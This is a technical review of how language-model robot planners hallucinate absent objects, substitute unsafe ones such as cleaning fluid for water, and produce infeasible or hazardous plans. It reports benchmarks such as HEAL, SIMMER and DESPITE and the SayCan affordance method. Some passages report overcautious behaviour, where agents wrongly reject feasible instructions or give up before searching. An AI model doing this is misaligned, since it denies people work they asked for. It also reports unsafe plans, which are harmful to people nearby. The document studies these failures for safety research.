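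Nothing moved in these rooms, so the nine loops show that the method finds obstacles the robot hasn't seen yet, but they provide little evidence about outdated records. Qian and colleagues tested changes to the scene separately and on a smaller scale. In simulation, they shifted a row of boxes between loops, and the camera turned more often towards the side that had changed. In a real office, they moved a large shelf between four visits, and the robot updated its map and chose a different route each time.

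The extra looking also added false obstacles. In the room with the sharpest turns, the method found 73% of the occupied space, while the others found at most 31%. But only 71% of the space it marked as occupied was correct, compared with at least 90% for the others. For a moving robot, a false obstacle is usually better than a missed one, because it causes a detour rather than a possible crash.

A robot fetching water could use its plan as well as its path to prioritize where to look. It would check the counter because `pick(water_bottle)` depends on what is there, and check the bookshelf later.

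## Plans that name objects the scene does not contain

Suppose the robot has just checked the counter, and its world state correctly lists a mug and a bottle of cleaning fluid. The planner receives this list with a request for water and still writes `pick(water_bottle)`. The language model adds the water bottle while writing the plan, whereas in perceptual hallucination the list itself would be wrong.

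The instruction makes this mistake more likely because "the water" presupposes that there is some. Researchers call this a false-premise instruction, and people often give one in good faith. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people misremembered an object's location in about one of every seven attempts.

Training also favours completing a task over refusing it. Su and colleagues point out that standard datasets for language-guided navigation are built on the assumption that every target exists, so agents usually have no way to report a missing target. Chakraborty and colleagues similarly argue that developers optimise most language models to complete tasks under ideal conditions. They examined the reasoning of two small models given a laundry task in a scene with no washing machine. Both models wrote that the machine was missing from the object list, then inferred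 from the task that there must be one and treated it as part of the scene.

### How HEAL tests planners

HEAL tests 12 language models on 2,574 prompts from VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. Each prompt contains a task and a text list of the objects in the scene, with their current and possible states. The model outputs goals, such as having the soap inside the washing machine and the machine switched on. Other software would turn these goals into actions, so any object the model invents in its goals would carry over into the plan.

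The researchers changed either the task or the list in four ways, using GPT-4o to write the distractors and synonyms.

| Change | Example | VirtualHome prompts | BEHAVIOR prompts | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added distractor | A task about shelving books also mentions a printer that isn't there | 338 | 100 | The original goals |
| Removed object | The task is to pack books, but the list has no books | 582 | 678 | No goals |
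| Synonym | The list has "washer" instead of "washing machine" | 338 | 100 | The original goals, with the listed names |
| Full contradiction | The task is to wash clothes, but the list has only a table, a cupboard and a plate | 338 | 100 | No goals |

### CHAIR and POPE

HEAL measures invented objects with two metrics that researchers first developed for image captions. CHAIR is the share of the objects in the output that aren't in the scene:

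$$\text{CHAIR} = \frac{\text{invented objects in the output}}{\text{all objects in the output}}$$

Suppose the scene contains a person, a counter, a mug, a tray, a sink and a bottle of cleaning fluid. The model's goals mention a water bottle, a glass, the person and the counter. The water bottle and the glass are not in the scene, so CHAIR is 2/4, or 50%. If the output also mentioned the other four real objects, CHAIR would fall to 2/8, or 25%, even though the model made the same two mistakes.

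POPE avoids this dependence on length. The researchers list objects that are absent from the scene, and POPE is the share of them that the output mentions. If the listed objects are a water bottle, a glass, a lemon and a kettle, both outputs score 2/4, or 50%. HEAL also calculates CHAIR for states, which counts states that are not on the list of allowed states, such as "arranged" for a chair. These errors were less common.

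### Results for weak and strong models

This table gives the VirtualHome results for six of the models. All columns except the last are CHAIR values for objects.

| Model | Unchanged | Distractor | Removed object | Synonym | Contradiction | Contradiction (POPE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7% | 25.6% | 20.4% | 17.0% | 38.5% | 66.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5% | 12.8% | 22.8% | 8.0% | 37.6% | 60.1% |
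| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 22.6% | 36.8% | 60.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 31.0% | 14.4% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 0.6% | 22.4% | 5.7% | 36.0% | 61.9% |

These models rarely invented objects when the prompts were unchanged. When the prompts contained a contradiction, the rate of invented objects rose from 3.7% to 38.5% for Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and from 0.0% to 6.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Even Gemini 2.0 Flash mentioned one in five of the absent objects included in the POPE test.

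Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that smaller models hallucinate more. That fits the distractor results, where GPT-4o did much better than Llama-3-8B, but the two models were almost equally bad under contradiction. Newer models were not always better: Gemini 2.5 Flash hallucinated six times as often as Gemini 2.0 Flash under contradiction, though its rate fell from 36.0% to 18.4% when the researchers turned off extended reasoning.

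Whether the model invented a missing object depended partly on the object's importance to the task. In one example, the researchers removed both the soap and the washing machine, and the model left out the soap but invented the machine. They attribute this to words that often occur together in training data. By the same reasoning, a planner asked for water might invent a bottle more readily than a coaster.

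BEHAVIOR tasks, such as placing a modem under a table, describe the desired result more directly than VirtualHome tasks such as writing an email, which leave the model to work out which objects it needs. In BEHAVIOR, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash invented no objects under contradiction, while GPT-4o had a CHAIR of 31.9% and Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, had one of 73.1%.

Under contradiction, every model had a lower POPE in BEHAVIOR than in VirtualHome, but four had a higher CHAIR. Gemma-2-9B's POPE, for example, was 19.7%. The model probably gave many outputs with no objects, which add nothing to CHAIR, and invented most of the objects in the rest.

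### Feedback and images

Chakraborty and colleagues let three small models correct their answers in VirtualHome after receiving feedback. General feedback said only that the answer was inconsistent with the scene, while specific feedback named the objects that weren't there. In the contradiction condition, Llama-3-8B's POPE score fell from 66.5% to 59.1% with general feedback and to 25.4% with specific feedback. The other two models still scored 34.7% and 42.4% with specific feedback.

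Specific feedback almost eliminated mentions of distractors, which a model can drop without giving up the task. But software that can name the invented object has already compared the output with the object list, so it can block the plan without asking the model to revise it. A retry also gives the model another chance to choose an unsuitable substitute.

The researchers also tested three small VLMs with distractors, giving them the scene as an image, as text or as both. Qwen-VL-7B did best with both, with a POPE of 24.4%, compared with 30.3% with text and 31.8% with the image. The other two models also did best with both. The team didn't test images in the other three conditions, since doing so would have required changing the simulated rooms, so the benefit may not extend to cases where the requested object is missing.

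### Harmless names and unsafe substitutes

In the synonym condition, some harmless changes of name count as hallucinations. If the list contains a "pail" and the model writes "bucket", it has still identified the right object. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's CHAIR rate was 31.0% in this condition, more than twice its rate in the contradiction condition, so its average across the four conditions would exaggerate how often it invents objects.

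Inconsistent names can still cause problems. In one output, the soap had to be inside the "pail" while the "bucket" had to be next to the sink. Software that treated these as two containers would look for one that didn't exist.

The metrics also miss unsafe plans that use only objects in the scene. Asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that didn't have one, a model set the goal of turning on the shower. Another output included a statement that there was no cat to pick up, but its goal was to pick up some clothes. Neither the shower nor the clothes count as invented objects. No robot or simulator carried out these text goals.

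Among the VirtualHome outputs without hallucinations under contradiction, 73.7% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correctly contained a refusal or an empty plan, compared with 66.4% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 19.0% of Llama-3.3-70B's. Most of Llama's outputs in this group were therefore plans for impossible tasks that named only objects in the scene.

When only one object was removed, each of the five models in this analysis refused or returned an empty plan in at most about 20% of outputs. Some of the other plans may have been reasonable, such as doing the laundry without the missing soap, but HEAL counts a response as correct only if it contains no plan.

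For the home robot, substituting the wrong object is more dangerous than inventing one. If the planner writes `pick(water_bottle)` and the world state has no such entry, the software can stop. But `pick(cleaning_fluid_1)` passes the same check, because the object exists and the arm can reach it.

### Newer models

Tests from 2026 use different prompts and metrics from HEAL's, so they can't show exactly how the rates have changed. They do indicate that the problem persists. The 1,250 instructions from Yeke and colleagues that named an absent object produced very different results across models:

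| Model | Declined to act |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23.2% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 31.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.2% |

GPT-5.4 Mini declined 12.7% of these instructions without extended reasoning and 4.6% at the highest reasoning setting. Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning may lead a model to devise a workaround.

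They also used a language model to group GPT-5.4's failures across all types of instruction. In 430 cases it invented a target, and in 90 it chose a lookalike, such as a toy apple instead of a real one. In another 287 it planned to search for the object and then act. Searching first can be sensible when the camera shows only part of a room, so some of those 287 failures may not be unsafe.

Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, gave GPT-5.4-mini a correct text map of a simulated flat and tested it on 40 navigation instructions that referred to things the flat didn't contain, such as "Go to the piano". A planner with the object list in its prompt rejected 67.5% of them. A planner that could look up objects in the map and had an explicit option to reject an instruction rejected 92.5%. A simple program with no language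 model, which matched words in the instruction to object types, rejected 82.5%.

These rates are much higher than the 12.7% for GPT-5.4 Mini in the image test. The tasks differ, but much of the difference probably comes from a correct list and an explicit option to decline, which also helped in the tests by Yeke and colleagues.

Sobczak and colleagues then added a separate check before planning. A language model scores the instruction from 0 to 1 for ambiguity ($s_a$), reference to absent things ($s_h$) and conflict with the map ($s_c$), and the software combines the scores:

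$$R = 0.30\,s_a + 0.40\,s_h + 0.30\,s_c$$

The robot acts if $R$ is at most 0.30, asks the user a question if $R$ is above 0.30 and at most 0.70, and otherwise rejects the instruction. If the requested object is clearly absent, $s_h$ might be 0.9 and the other scores zero. $R$ would then be 0.36, and the robot would ask a question. A separate rule therefore rejects any instruction with $s_h$ above 0.8.

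This check rejected 82.5% of the instructions about absent things, fewer than the planner with map lookup alone. It rejected more of the conflicting instructions, such as a request for a refrigerator in the bedroom (96.7% compared with 86.7%). But it reduced the share of correct plans for valid multi-step tasks from 65.6% to 42.6%.

Tests of software agents show the same tendency. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), agents recognised that a task was unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts. They wrongly declared a solvable task impossible in one of 1,440 attempts. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5 handled unsolvable tasks best, but that models generally caught explicit conflicts more often than missing information. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), GPT-5.5 was less likely than the open Qwen models to continue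 with an impossible task. Some newer models therefore recognise impossible tasks better, but these results don't show that the error rate has fallen generally.

### Restricting the planner to listed objects

Constrained decoding can keep unlisted names out of a plan. A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) explains how additional software checks which tokens would keep the output valid and sets the probability of the others to zero, so the model chooses only from the valid tokens.

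The next table shows how this can produce a substitution. The probabilities are invented, and each name counts as one token for simplicity.

| Next name | No restriction | Listed objects only | Listed objects or `cannot_do` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `water_bottle` | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| `cleaning_fluid_1` | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| `mug_1` | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| `cannot_do` | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 |

When the model can name any object, it usually names the requested water bottle, and the software can reject the plan because the scene doesn't contain one. When the model must choose from a list of objects in the scene, the cleaning fluid becomes its most likely choice. This restriction prevents the hallucination, but the software no longer gets evidence that the requested object is missing.

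Allowing `cannot_do` makes a correct answer available, but in this example the model would output it only one time in ten. The prompt or further training also has to make refusal more likely when the object is absent.

*Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends constrained decoding to preconditions and goals. The software tracks the effects of earlier actions, so the model can't plan to put a plate in a closed dishwasher. It also favours actions from which the model is likely to complete a valid plan. On 100 household tasks, this raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B's plans that were executable from 1% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed from 0% to 47%.

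If the software can prove that a task is impossible, however, it drops the preconditions and goals and enforces only the format, so the model still writes a plan. A robot should instead stop when it has such a proof. The method also depends on an accurate record of the scene. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) addresses planning from images, where the system must first build that record through perception and interaction.

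A safer design could have the model write down the requested object before it chooses an entry from the list. For "Bring me the water", it would write "water", without being restricted to the list, and ordinary code would then look for a matching entry. If there were none, the robot would stop before the model could choose the cleaning fluid. The code would still need to recognise synonyms, so that a request for the washing machine could match an entry called "washer".

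A refusal option can also cause unnecessary refusals. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark for Ambiguity- and Infeasibility-Aware Instruction-to-Plan Grounding* (2026) examines 12 of the lowest-scoring plans from its best system and finds that in two of them the system wrongly rejected a feasible instruction. Su and colleagues found that adding a "not found" option to a navigation agent could make it give up before it had properly searched the room.

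Their method first uses a trained model to reach the right room, then uses language and vision-language models to guide the search. It scored 6.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines reaching the room, searching it efficiently and making the right decision, compared with 4.2 for the best existing agent. Robots therefore still struggle to report an absence reliably when they have to search for the object. When the home robot can't find the water, it should tell the person where it looked, so that they can suggest another place.

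## Affordance mistakes and affordance scoring

An affordance mistake is a step that the robot can't carry out, even though every object named in the plan is in the room and has the right label and position. Some actions are impossible because of the object, such as pouring a solid or chopping a liquid. Others are impossible because of the robot. A one-armed robot, for example, can't hold a bottle and unscrew its cap at the same time. An action can also be impossible only temporarily. A robot that can normally pick up the water bottle can't do so while it is holding a mug, or while the cleaning fluid blocks the gripper's path. These temporary limits are the hardest for a planner to account for, because every step in the plan can change them.

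### How often planners break physical limits

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) had six language models plan 100 cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen. The kitchen's 77 actions and 262 objects come from recipes on two how-to websites. GPT-5.4 extracted them and drafted their definitions, which the researchers corrected by hand. Each action has preconditions and effects. For example, `grab` requires an empty hand and an object the robot can lift.

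The models received all these definitions and a reminder that the robot can hold only one object at a time and must open a cupboard before taking something out of it. Each model wrote a complete plan, and an ordinary program then simulated the plan line by line and recorded two kinds of failure. An immediate failure is a step that can't run, such as grabbing an egg while holding a bowl. A latent failure spoils the result or leaves a hazard even though every step runs, as when the robot slices raw chicken and then cuts salad on the same unwashed board.

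| Model | Plans with an immediate failure | Plans with a latent failure | Plans with no failure | Immediate failures per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 56% | 13% | 1.75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 32% | 17% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 29% | 11% | 2.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 52% | 0% | 5.44 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96% | 48% | 1% | 4.88 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 46% | 1% | 4.42 |

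The tasks average about 27 actions, and GPT-5.4 made roughly one impossible step in fifteen. At that rate, a four-step plan to fetch water would fail much less often than one of these tasks. GPT-5.4 ran at its low reasoning setting, which probably made its results worse.

The most common immediate failures were steps the robot's body could not carry out, such as slicing a lemon without first picking up the knife. Other steps were incompatible with an object's state, such as pouring from an empty container, or with its properties, such as putting something inside an object that isn't a container. Only a small share of failures involved invented objects or actions. The mix was similar for all six models, although the stronger ones made fewer mistakes overall.

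### SayCan

One way to prevent affordance mistakes is to estimate, before each step, whether the robot can do it. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approach for robots directed by language models. Its system, SayCan, has a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". The language model gives each description a probability of being the next line in the plan, rather than writing the plan freely.

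A second model, called a value function, estimates from the current camera image how likely each skill is to succeed. Ahn and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the robot completed a skill and 0 when it didn't. If a skill succeeds with probability $p$, the expected reward is $1 \times p + 0 \times (1-p) = p$. So when the value function predicts the expected reward, it is also predicting the probability of success. This prediction is the affordance score.

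SayCan multiplies the two numbers:

$$p(c_i \mid i, s, \ell_\pi) \propto p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi) \times p(\ell_\pi \mid i)$$

Here $i$ is the instruction, $s$ is the current state, and $\ell_\pi$ is the description of skill $\pi$. The left side is the probability that the skill makes progress on the instruction. On the right, the first factor is the affordance score and the second is the language score. The system then works in a loop:

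1. The language model scores every skill, given the instruction and the steps so far.
2. The value function scores every skill from the current image.
3. The software multiplies each pair of scores, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product.
4. The software adds that skill to the plan and starts again, until "done" has the highest product.

The product is a probability of progress only under several assumptions. One is that a skill, if it succeeds, advances the task with a probability equal to its language score. But the language score measures how likely a piece of text is, so it also depends on wording. Ahn and colleagues found that a mismatch between "a" and "an" or a prompt with too many examples about one object could distort the score.

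The formula also counts every failed skill as zero progress. That is accurate when the gripper closes on air, but not when the arm knocks the bottle onto the floor and leaves the situation worse than before.

Finally, the affordance scores have to be accurate and comparable between skills. The value function's raw outputs weren't usable as probabilities, so the researchers rescaled those for picking up objects with

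$$p_{pick} = \frac{v - 0.2}{0.5 - 0.2}$$

and cut off the result at 0 and 1. They chose the limits by experiment. A raw output of 0.455 would become 0.85. Other skills had no learned score at all. Putting an object down always scored 1.0, and "done" always scored 0.1. "Find" used the distance to the object's location, which the researchers assumed the robot already knew.

The pick skill's value function also didn't match the model that moved the arm. The value function was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, but a different model, trained on human demonstrations, controlled the arm because it succeeded more often. The score therefore estimated the success of a similar movement rather than the one the robot was about to make.

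### What SayCan achieved in 2022

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in an office kitchen and a mock version of it. They used PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time. Three people judged, by majority vote, whether each plan was right and whether the robot carried it out.

| Version | Correct plan | Correct execution |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan, mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| SayCan, real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
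| Language score alone | 67% | – |
| Free text, matched to the nearest skill | 74% | – |

The value functions helped most when the right step depended on the current state. For example, a robot told to put a can on the counter shouldn't look for the can if it is already holding it. There were only 11 instructions of this kind. The language score alone produced a correct plan for 2 of them (18%), and SayCan for 7 (64%). When the instruction spelled out the steps, as in "pick up the apple and bring it to me", 93% of plans were correct with or without the value functions.

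Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of the errors to the language model, which often ended long tasks too early, and 35% to the affordance scores. Only 16 plans failed in the mock kitchen, so 35% is about six plans. Language models have improved a great deal since PaLM, so if the value functions had stayed the same, there would probably be fewer errors now, with a larger share of them due to affordance scores.

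### When the value function mistakes the bottle

Suppose a person asks for water, but the counter holds only cleaning fluid. The value function either misidentifies the cleaning fluid as water or correctly detects that there is no water to pick up.

| Skill | Language score | Affordance, fooled | Product | Affordance, correct | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the water bottle | 0.50 | 0.85 | **0.425** | 0.10 | 0.050 |
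| Find the water bottle | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.95 | **0.285** |
| Pick up the cleaning fluid | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The wrong score makes the robot pick up the cleaning fluid instead of looking for the water. The value function doesn't have to be badly wrong for this to happen, because the robot chooses "pick up the water bottle" whenever that action's affordance score is above 0.57.

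The last row shows why the language model can't prevent the mistake. The model correctly gives "pick up the cleaning fluid" a very low score, since nobody asked for that. But the grounding error is in the value function, which links the words "water bottle" to the cleaning fluid in the image. The language model gives "water bottle" a high score, so the robot reaches the wrong bottle.

Even the correct score may only delay the problem. After the robot has gone where it expects the water, SayCan's rules stop it from choosing "find" again immediately. The language score for picking up the bottle might now rise to 0.70, giving a product of 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07. If the language model gives "done" a score of 0.05, its product is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The robot chooses the grasp despite its one-in-ten chance of success, because the software only compares options with each other and sets no minimum score.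 A designer could add a minimum and have the robot report that it can't find the water when every grasp falls below it.

SayCan bases the score of 0.95 for "find" on the distance to a stored location, so the score stays high even when someone has taken the bottle away.

### Scoring word by word

SayCan has to score every skill at every step, which becomes impractical when the robot can combine many actions with many objects. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Decoding*, apply the scores while the language model is still writing the command. For a command of $N$ tokens, $w_1$ to $w_N$, they use

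$$p(w_{1:N} \mid s, \ell) \propto \prod_{n=1}^{N} p_{LLM}(w_n \mid w_{1:n-1}, \ell) \; p_G(w_{1:n} \mid s)$$

where $\ell$ is the instruction and $s$ the state of the scene. At each token, the language model proposes ways to continue, and a grounding function $p_G$ scores how well the command so far fits the scene. The software multiplies the scores and, in the simplest version, keeps the best token. Constrained decoding, described earlier, only allows or forbids a token, whereas this method can also make a token more or less likely.

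The grounding function has to handle unfinished commands. After "pick up", it should give a high score if there is anything the robot can pick up. Once an object's name follows, the score should stay high only if the robot can pick up that object.

The derivation assumes that the instruction and the state of the scene are independent, both in general and once the command is known, and that all commands are equally likely beforehand. Independence is doubtful in a home, because people mostly ask for water when there is some. The request is therefore evidence that water is available, which the formula doesn't use.

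An advantage of this method is that the grounding function can be a product of several scores. Huang and colleagues combine affordances with safety rules and personal preferences, for instance when a simulated robot packs food and utensils into boxes. They suggest hand-written rules where safety requires a strict limit. The next table reuses the invented probabilities from the constrained decoding example. It treats each name as one token and assumes the software correctly recognises that there is no water.

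| Next name | Language score | Affordance | Product | Safety | Product with safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `water_bottle` | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 1.00 | 0.018 |
| `cleaning_fluid_1` | 0.06 | 0.90 | **0.054** | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| `mug_1` | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.027 | 1.00 | **0.027** |

Without the safety score, an accurate affordance score leads the robot to the cleaning fluid, because the robot can pick it up and can't pick up water that isn't there. With the safety score, the robot brings an empty mug instead, which is harmless, though telling the person there was no water would be better. The safety score works only because the software has the correct label for the bottle of cleaning fluid. If the fluid were labeled as water, the safety score would be 1.00.

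Huang and colleagues note that some grounding models, such as CLIP and open-vocabulary detectors, connect words to images without accounting for the robot's body. A detector can give a high score to a bottle at the back of a shelf even if the arm can't reach it.

### What came after value functions

Many newer systems no longer choose from a scored list. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) contrasts SayCan's predefined skills with later systems such as π0.5, in which a VLM generates each subtask as free-form text. The robot is no longer limited to a fixed set of skills, but the system loses its built-in check on whether an attempt can succeed. Researchers have replaced that check with several others.

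The simplest approach is to have the model itself judge whether each step is feasible. Lu and colleagues tested prompting the model to work out, before writing each step, where the robot is, what it is holding, whether the preconditions are met, and what the step will change.

| Model | Immediate failures per plan | With step-by-step checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.75 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.64 | 0.54 |
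| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.97 | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.88 | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.44 | 4.38 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 4.42 | 4.12 |

The improvements in the first two rows can't be attributed to the prompt alone, because when the researchers used it, they also raised GPT-5.4's reasoning setting from low to high and turned on extended thinking for Claude Opus 4.6. They report no such change for the other four models, of which DeepSeek improved greatly and Qwen hardly at all. Even with the checks, 46% of GPT-5.4's plans contained at least one failure of some kind.

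These models worked from text. *ADAPT* (2026) adds a separate module for assessing affordances to existing planners. In its tasks, the agent has to perceive an object's state and infer unstated preconditions. The module made the planners more successful in both familiar and unfamiliar environments. A VLM fine-tuned for this assessed affordances better than GPT-4o, so a general model isn't necessarily the best choice for assessing what a robot can do.

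A robot can also learn which actions are feasible by trying them. In *Learning Affordances at Inference-Time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a VLM receives a list of the objects in view and a description of the kinds of command a VLA can follow, but no information about when each command is feasible. The VLM writes a plan, the VLA carries out the steps, and recordings show what worked. This measures the actual robot's abilities, which SayCan's value function did only indirectly. However, the attempts carry a risk, since a failed grasp can break a glass.

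A motion planner like the one in Hong and colleagues' pouring robot is more exact than a learned score for checking reach and collisions, as long as the recorded positions are right. But it can't detect that a bottle is slippery or too heavy.

Some recent work uses "affordance" in a different sense. *Afford-VLA* (2026) describes a VLA that first marks the region of the image where the robot should act, giving each pixel a value between 0 and 1, and then uses this mask to produce the motion. The mask marks where to grasp, so a high value does not mean that the grasp is likely to succeed.

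### Feasible plans that aren't safe

SayCan checks whether an action is feasible, but its formula contains no term for harm. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) nonetheless describes SayCan's value function as keeping the language model from suggesting "impossible or harmful actions". Feasibility and safety do overlap, since attempting an impossible grasp can break a bottle. Ahn and colleagues also removed training demonstrations in which the robot collided with something, which should make its movements safer but does not address whether the robot should hand someone that particular bottle.

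Lu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 feedback from the simulator after every step, using ReAct, a method that alternates between reasoning and acting. Immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, so almost every step was now possible. Latent failures, however, rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The simulator reported blocked actions but gave no signal when the robot contaminated food or left the stove on, and the researchers suggest that the extra steps created more opportunities for such mistakes.

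They found the same division when they split their step-by-step prompt in two. Tracking the state of the kitchen cut immediate failures to 0.69 but left latent ones at 1.13. Checking for hazards cut latent failures to 0.55 and hardly changed the immediate ones.

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this difference in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*. Their benchmark, DESPITE, contains 12,279 tasks based on household simulations, hospital injury records and a database of social norms. A language model wrote the tasks, software checked that each had both a safe and an unsafe solution, and people reviewed those that passed.

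In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Putting it on the table or in a closed drawer achieves the goal. The model receives the fact `child_near(table)`, but not the rule that a knife on that table is dangerous, so it has to infer the danger. A program then runs the plan and adds to a danger counter whenever an action meets a hidden condition. A plan is feasible if it reaches the goal, and safe if it also keeps the counter at zero.

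The researchers tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a working plan for only 0.4% of them, but more than 28% of its plans were dangerous. Among the five models that solved over 90% of the tasks, the share of working plans that were also safe ranged from 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 81.4% for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting. DeepSeek-V3.2 with extended reasoning solved almost exactly as many tasks as GPT-5, but only 56.7% of its working plans were safe.

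To separate the two abilities, Zhang and colleagues also calculated how often a model avoids danger whether or not its plan works. For this measure, which they call safety intention, the program changes the simulated state so that each action can run, and then checks the danger counter. Across the 23 models, the share of tasks completed safely was close to a simple product:

$$S \approx F \times SI$$

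where $F$ is the share of feasible plans and $SI$ is safety intention. From Llama's version with 3 billion parameters to the one with 405 billion, $F$ rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, while $SI$ rose only from 41.4% to 52.0%. The larger model completed more tasks safely mainly because more of its plans worked. Three reasoning models from OpenAI and Google had a safety intention of 71% to 81%, so a higher level is possible, but the companies haven't published enough about their training to explain it.

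The models would probably produce safe plans more often on ordinary tasks, because the researchers chose these 1,044 for their difficulty. The tests date from November 2025, and newer models may do better. But the descriptions contained almost nothing irrelevant, which made the test easier. When the researchers added up to 64 unnecessary actions to some tasks, GPT-5-mini still produced working plans nearly every time, but its rate of safe plans fell by 22.9 percentage points.

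Models had particular difficulty avoiding harm to things near the target. At least one model produced an unsafe plan in about 74% of the tasks that endangered surrounding objects or the environment, compared with 65% of those that endangered a person. A planner focused on the water bottle could similarly overlook how moving it would affect the open bottle of cleaning fluid beside it.

DESPITE gives the models a complete and correct description of the scene, so none of these dangerous plans came from a grounding error. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* also tests planning from formal descriptions, using 942 scenarios, and scores whether models refuse unsafe commands separately from whether their plans are safe. On a real robot, errors in the scene description add to the failures that these tests measure.

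Even an accurate affordance score can hide doubt about what a bottle contains. "Pick up the water bottle" succeeds only if the object is the water bottle and the grasp holds, so the score is roughly the product of two probabilities. These invented cases give almost the same result:

| | Chance it is water | Chance the grasp holds | Affordance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful liquid, easy grasp | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
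| Known liquid, harder grasp | 0.995 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

In the first case, there is a one in ten chance that the robot brings the person the wrong liquid. In the second, the most likely failure is a dropped bottle. SayCan would treat the two cases alike. A safer design would keep the probabilities separate and set a limit for each based on how much harm an error would do. With the earlier threshold of 0.99 for handing someone a drink, the robot would reject the first bottle however easy it was to grasp, but could attempt the second.

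## Grounding inside vision-language-action models

A VLA can bring the right bottle without having linked the word "water" to anything it sees. Suppose that in every training demonstration from one kitchen, the person asks for water, which stands on the left of the counter, with cleaning fluid on the right. A model can succeed there by learning to reach left in that kitchen, or by learning to reach left whenever the request includes the word "water". If someone swaps the bottles, a model that learned either rule will pick up the cleaning fluid.

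Researchers call these substitutes for grounding "shortcuts". *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. In a scene shortcut, the arm carries out the task the model learned in that scene, whatever the instruction. In an instruction shortcut, the model links the instruction to the place where the requested object stood during training, regardless of where the object is now.

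### Why ordinary tests miss shortcuts

Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that many groups use to train and test VLAs. Its test tasks repeat the training tasks with tiny changes in object position, and leading VLAs complete more than 90% of them.

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, use "scene entropy" to measure how much a training scene leaves for the instruction to decide:

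$$H = \sum_i w_i \sum_j q_{ij} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{ij}}$$

$w_i$ is the share of training demonstrations recorded in scene $i$, and $q_{ij}$ is the share of scene $i$'s demonstrations that show task $j$. If every scene has only one task, $H$ is 0 bits and the image alone identifies the task. If every scene has 16 equally common tasks, $H$ is 4 bits. For LIBERO, $H$ is 0.88 bits.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested the consequence by removing the instruction altogether.

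| Model | With instruction | Without instruction | Without instruction, Goal tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |

The Goal tasks all share one scene, so the image doesn't show which task the person wants. In the other scenes, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 often completed the expected task even though nobody had asked for it.

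### Removing the object or scrambling the instruction

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 after changing the objects, positions, instructions and surroundings in the LIBERO benchmark. In one example, the instruction was to put the salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the gripper closed on air where the dressing usually stood. The arm also made almost the same movement when the instruction was "xxx" or a string of random letters.

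A grounding error in a vision-language-action model shows only in the robot's movement, whereas the plans in HEAL named the hallucinated object in writing.

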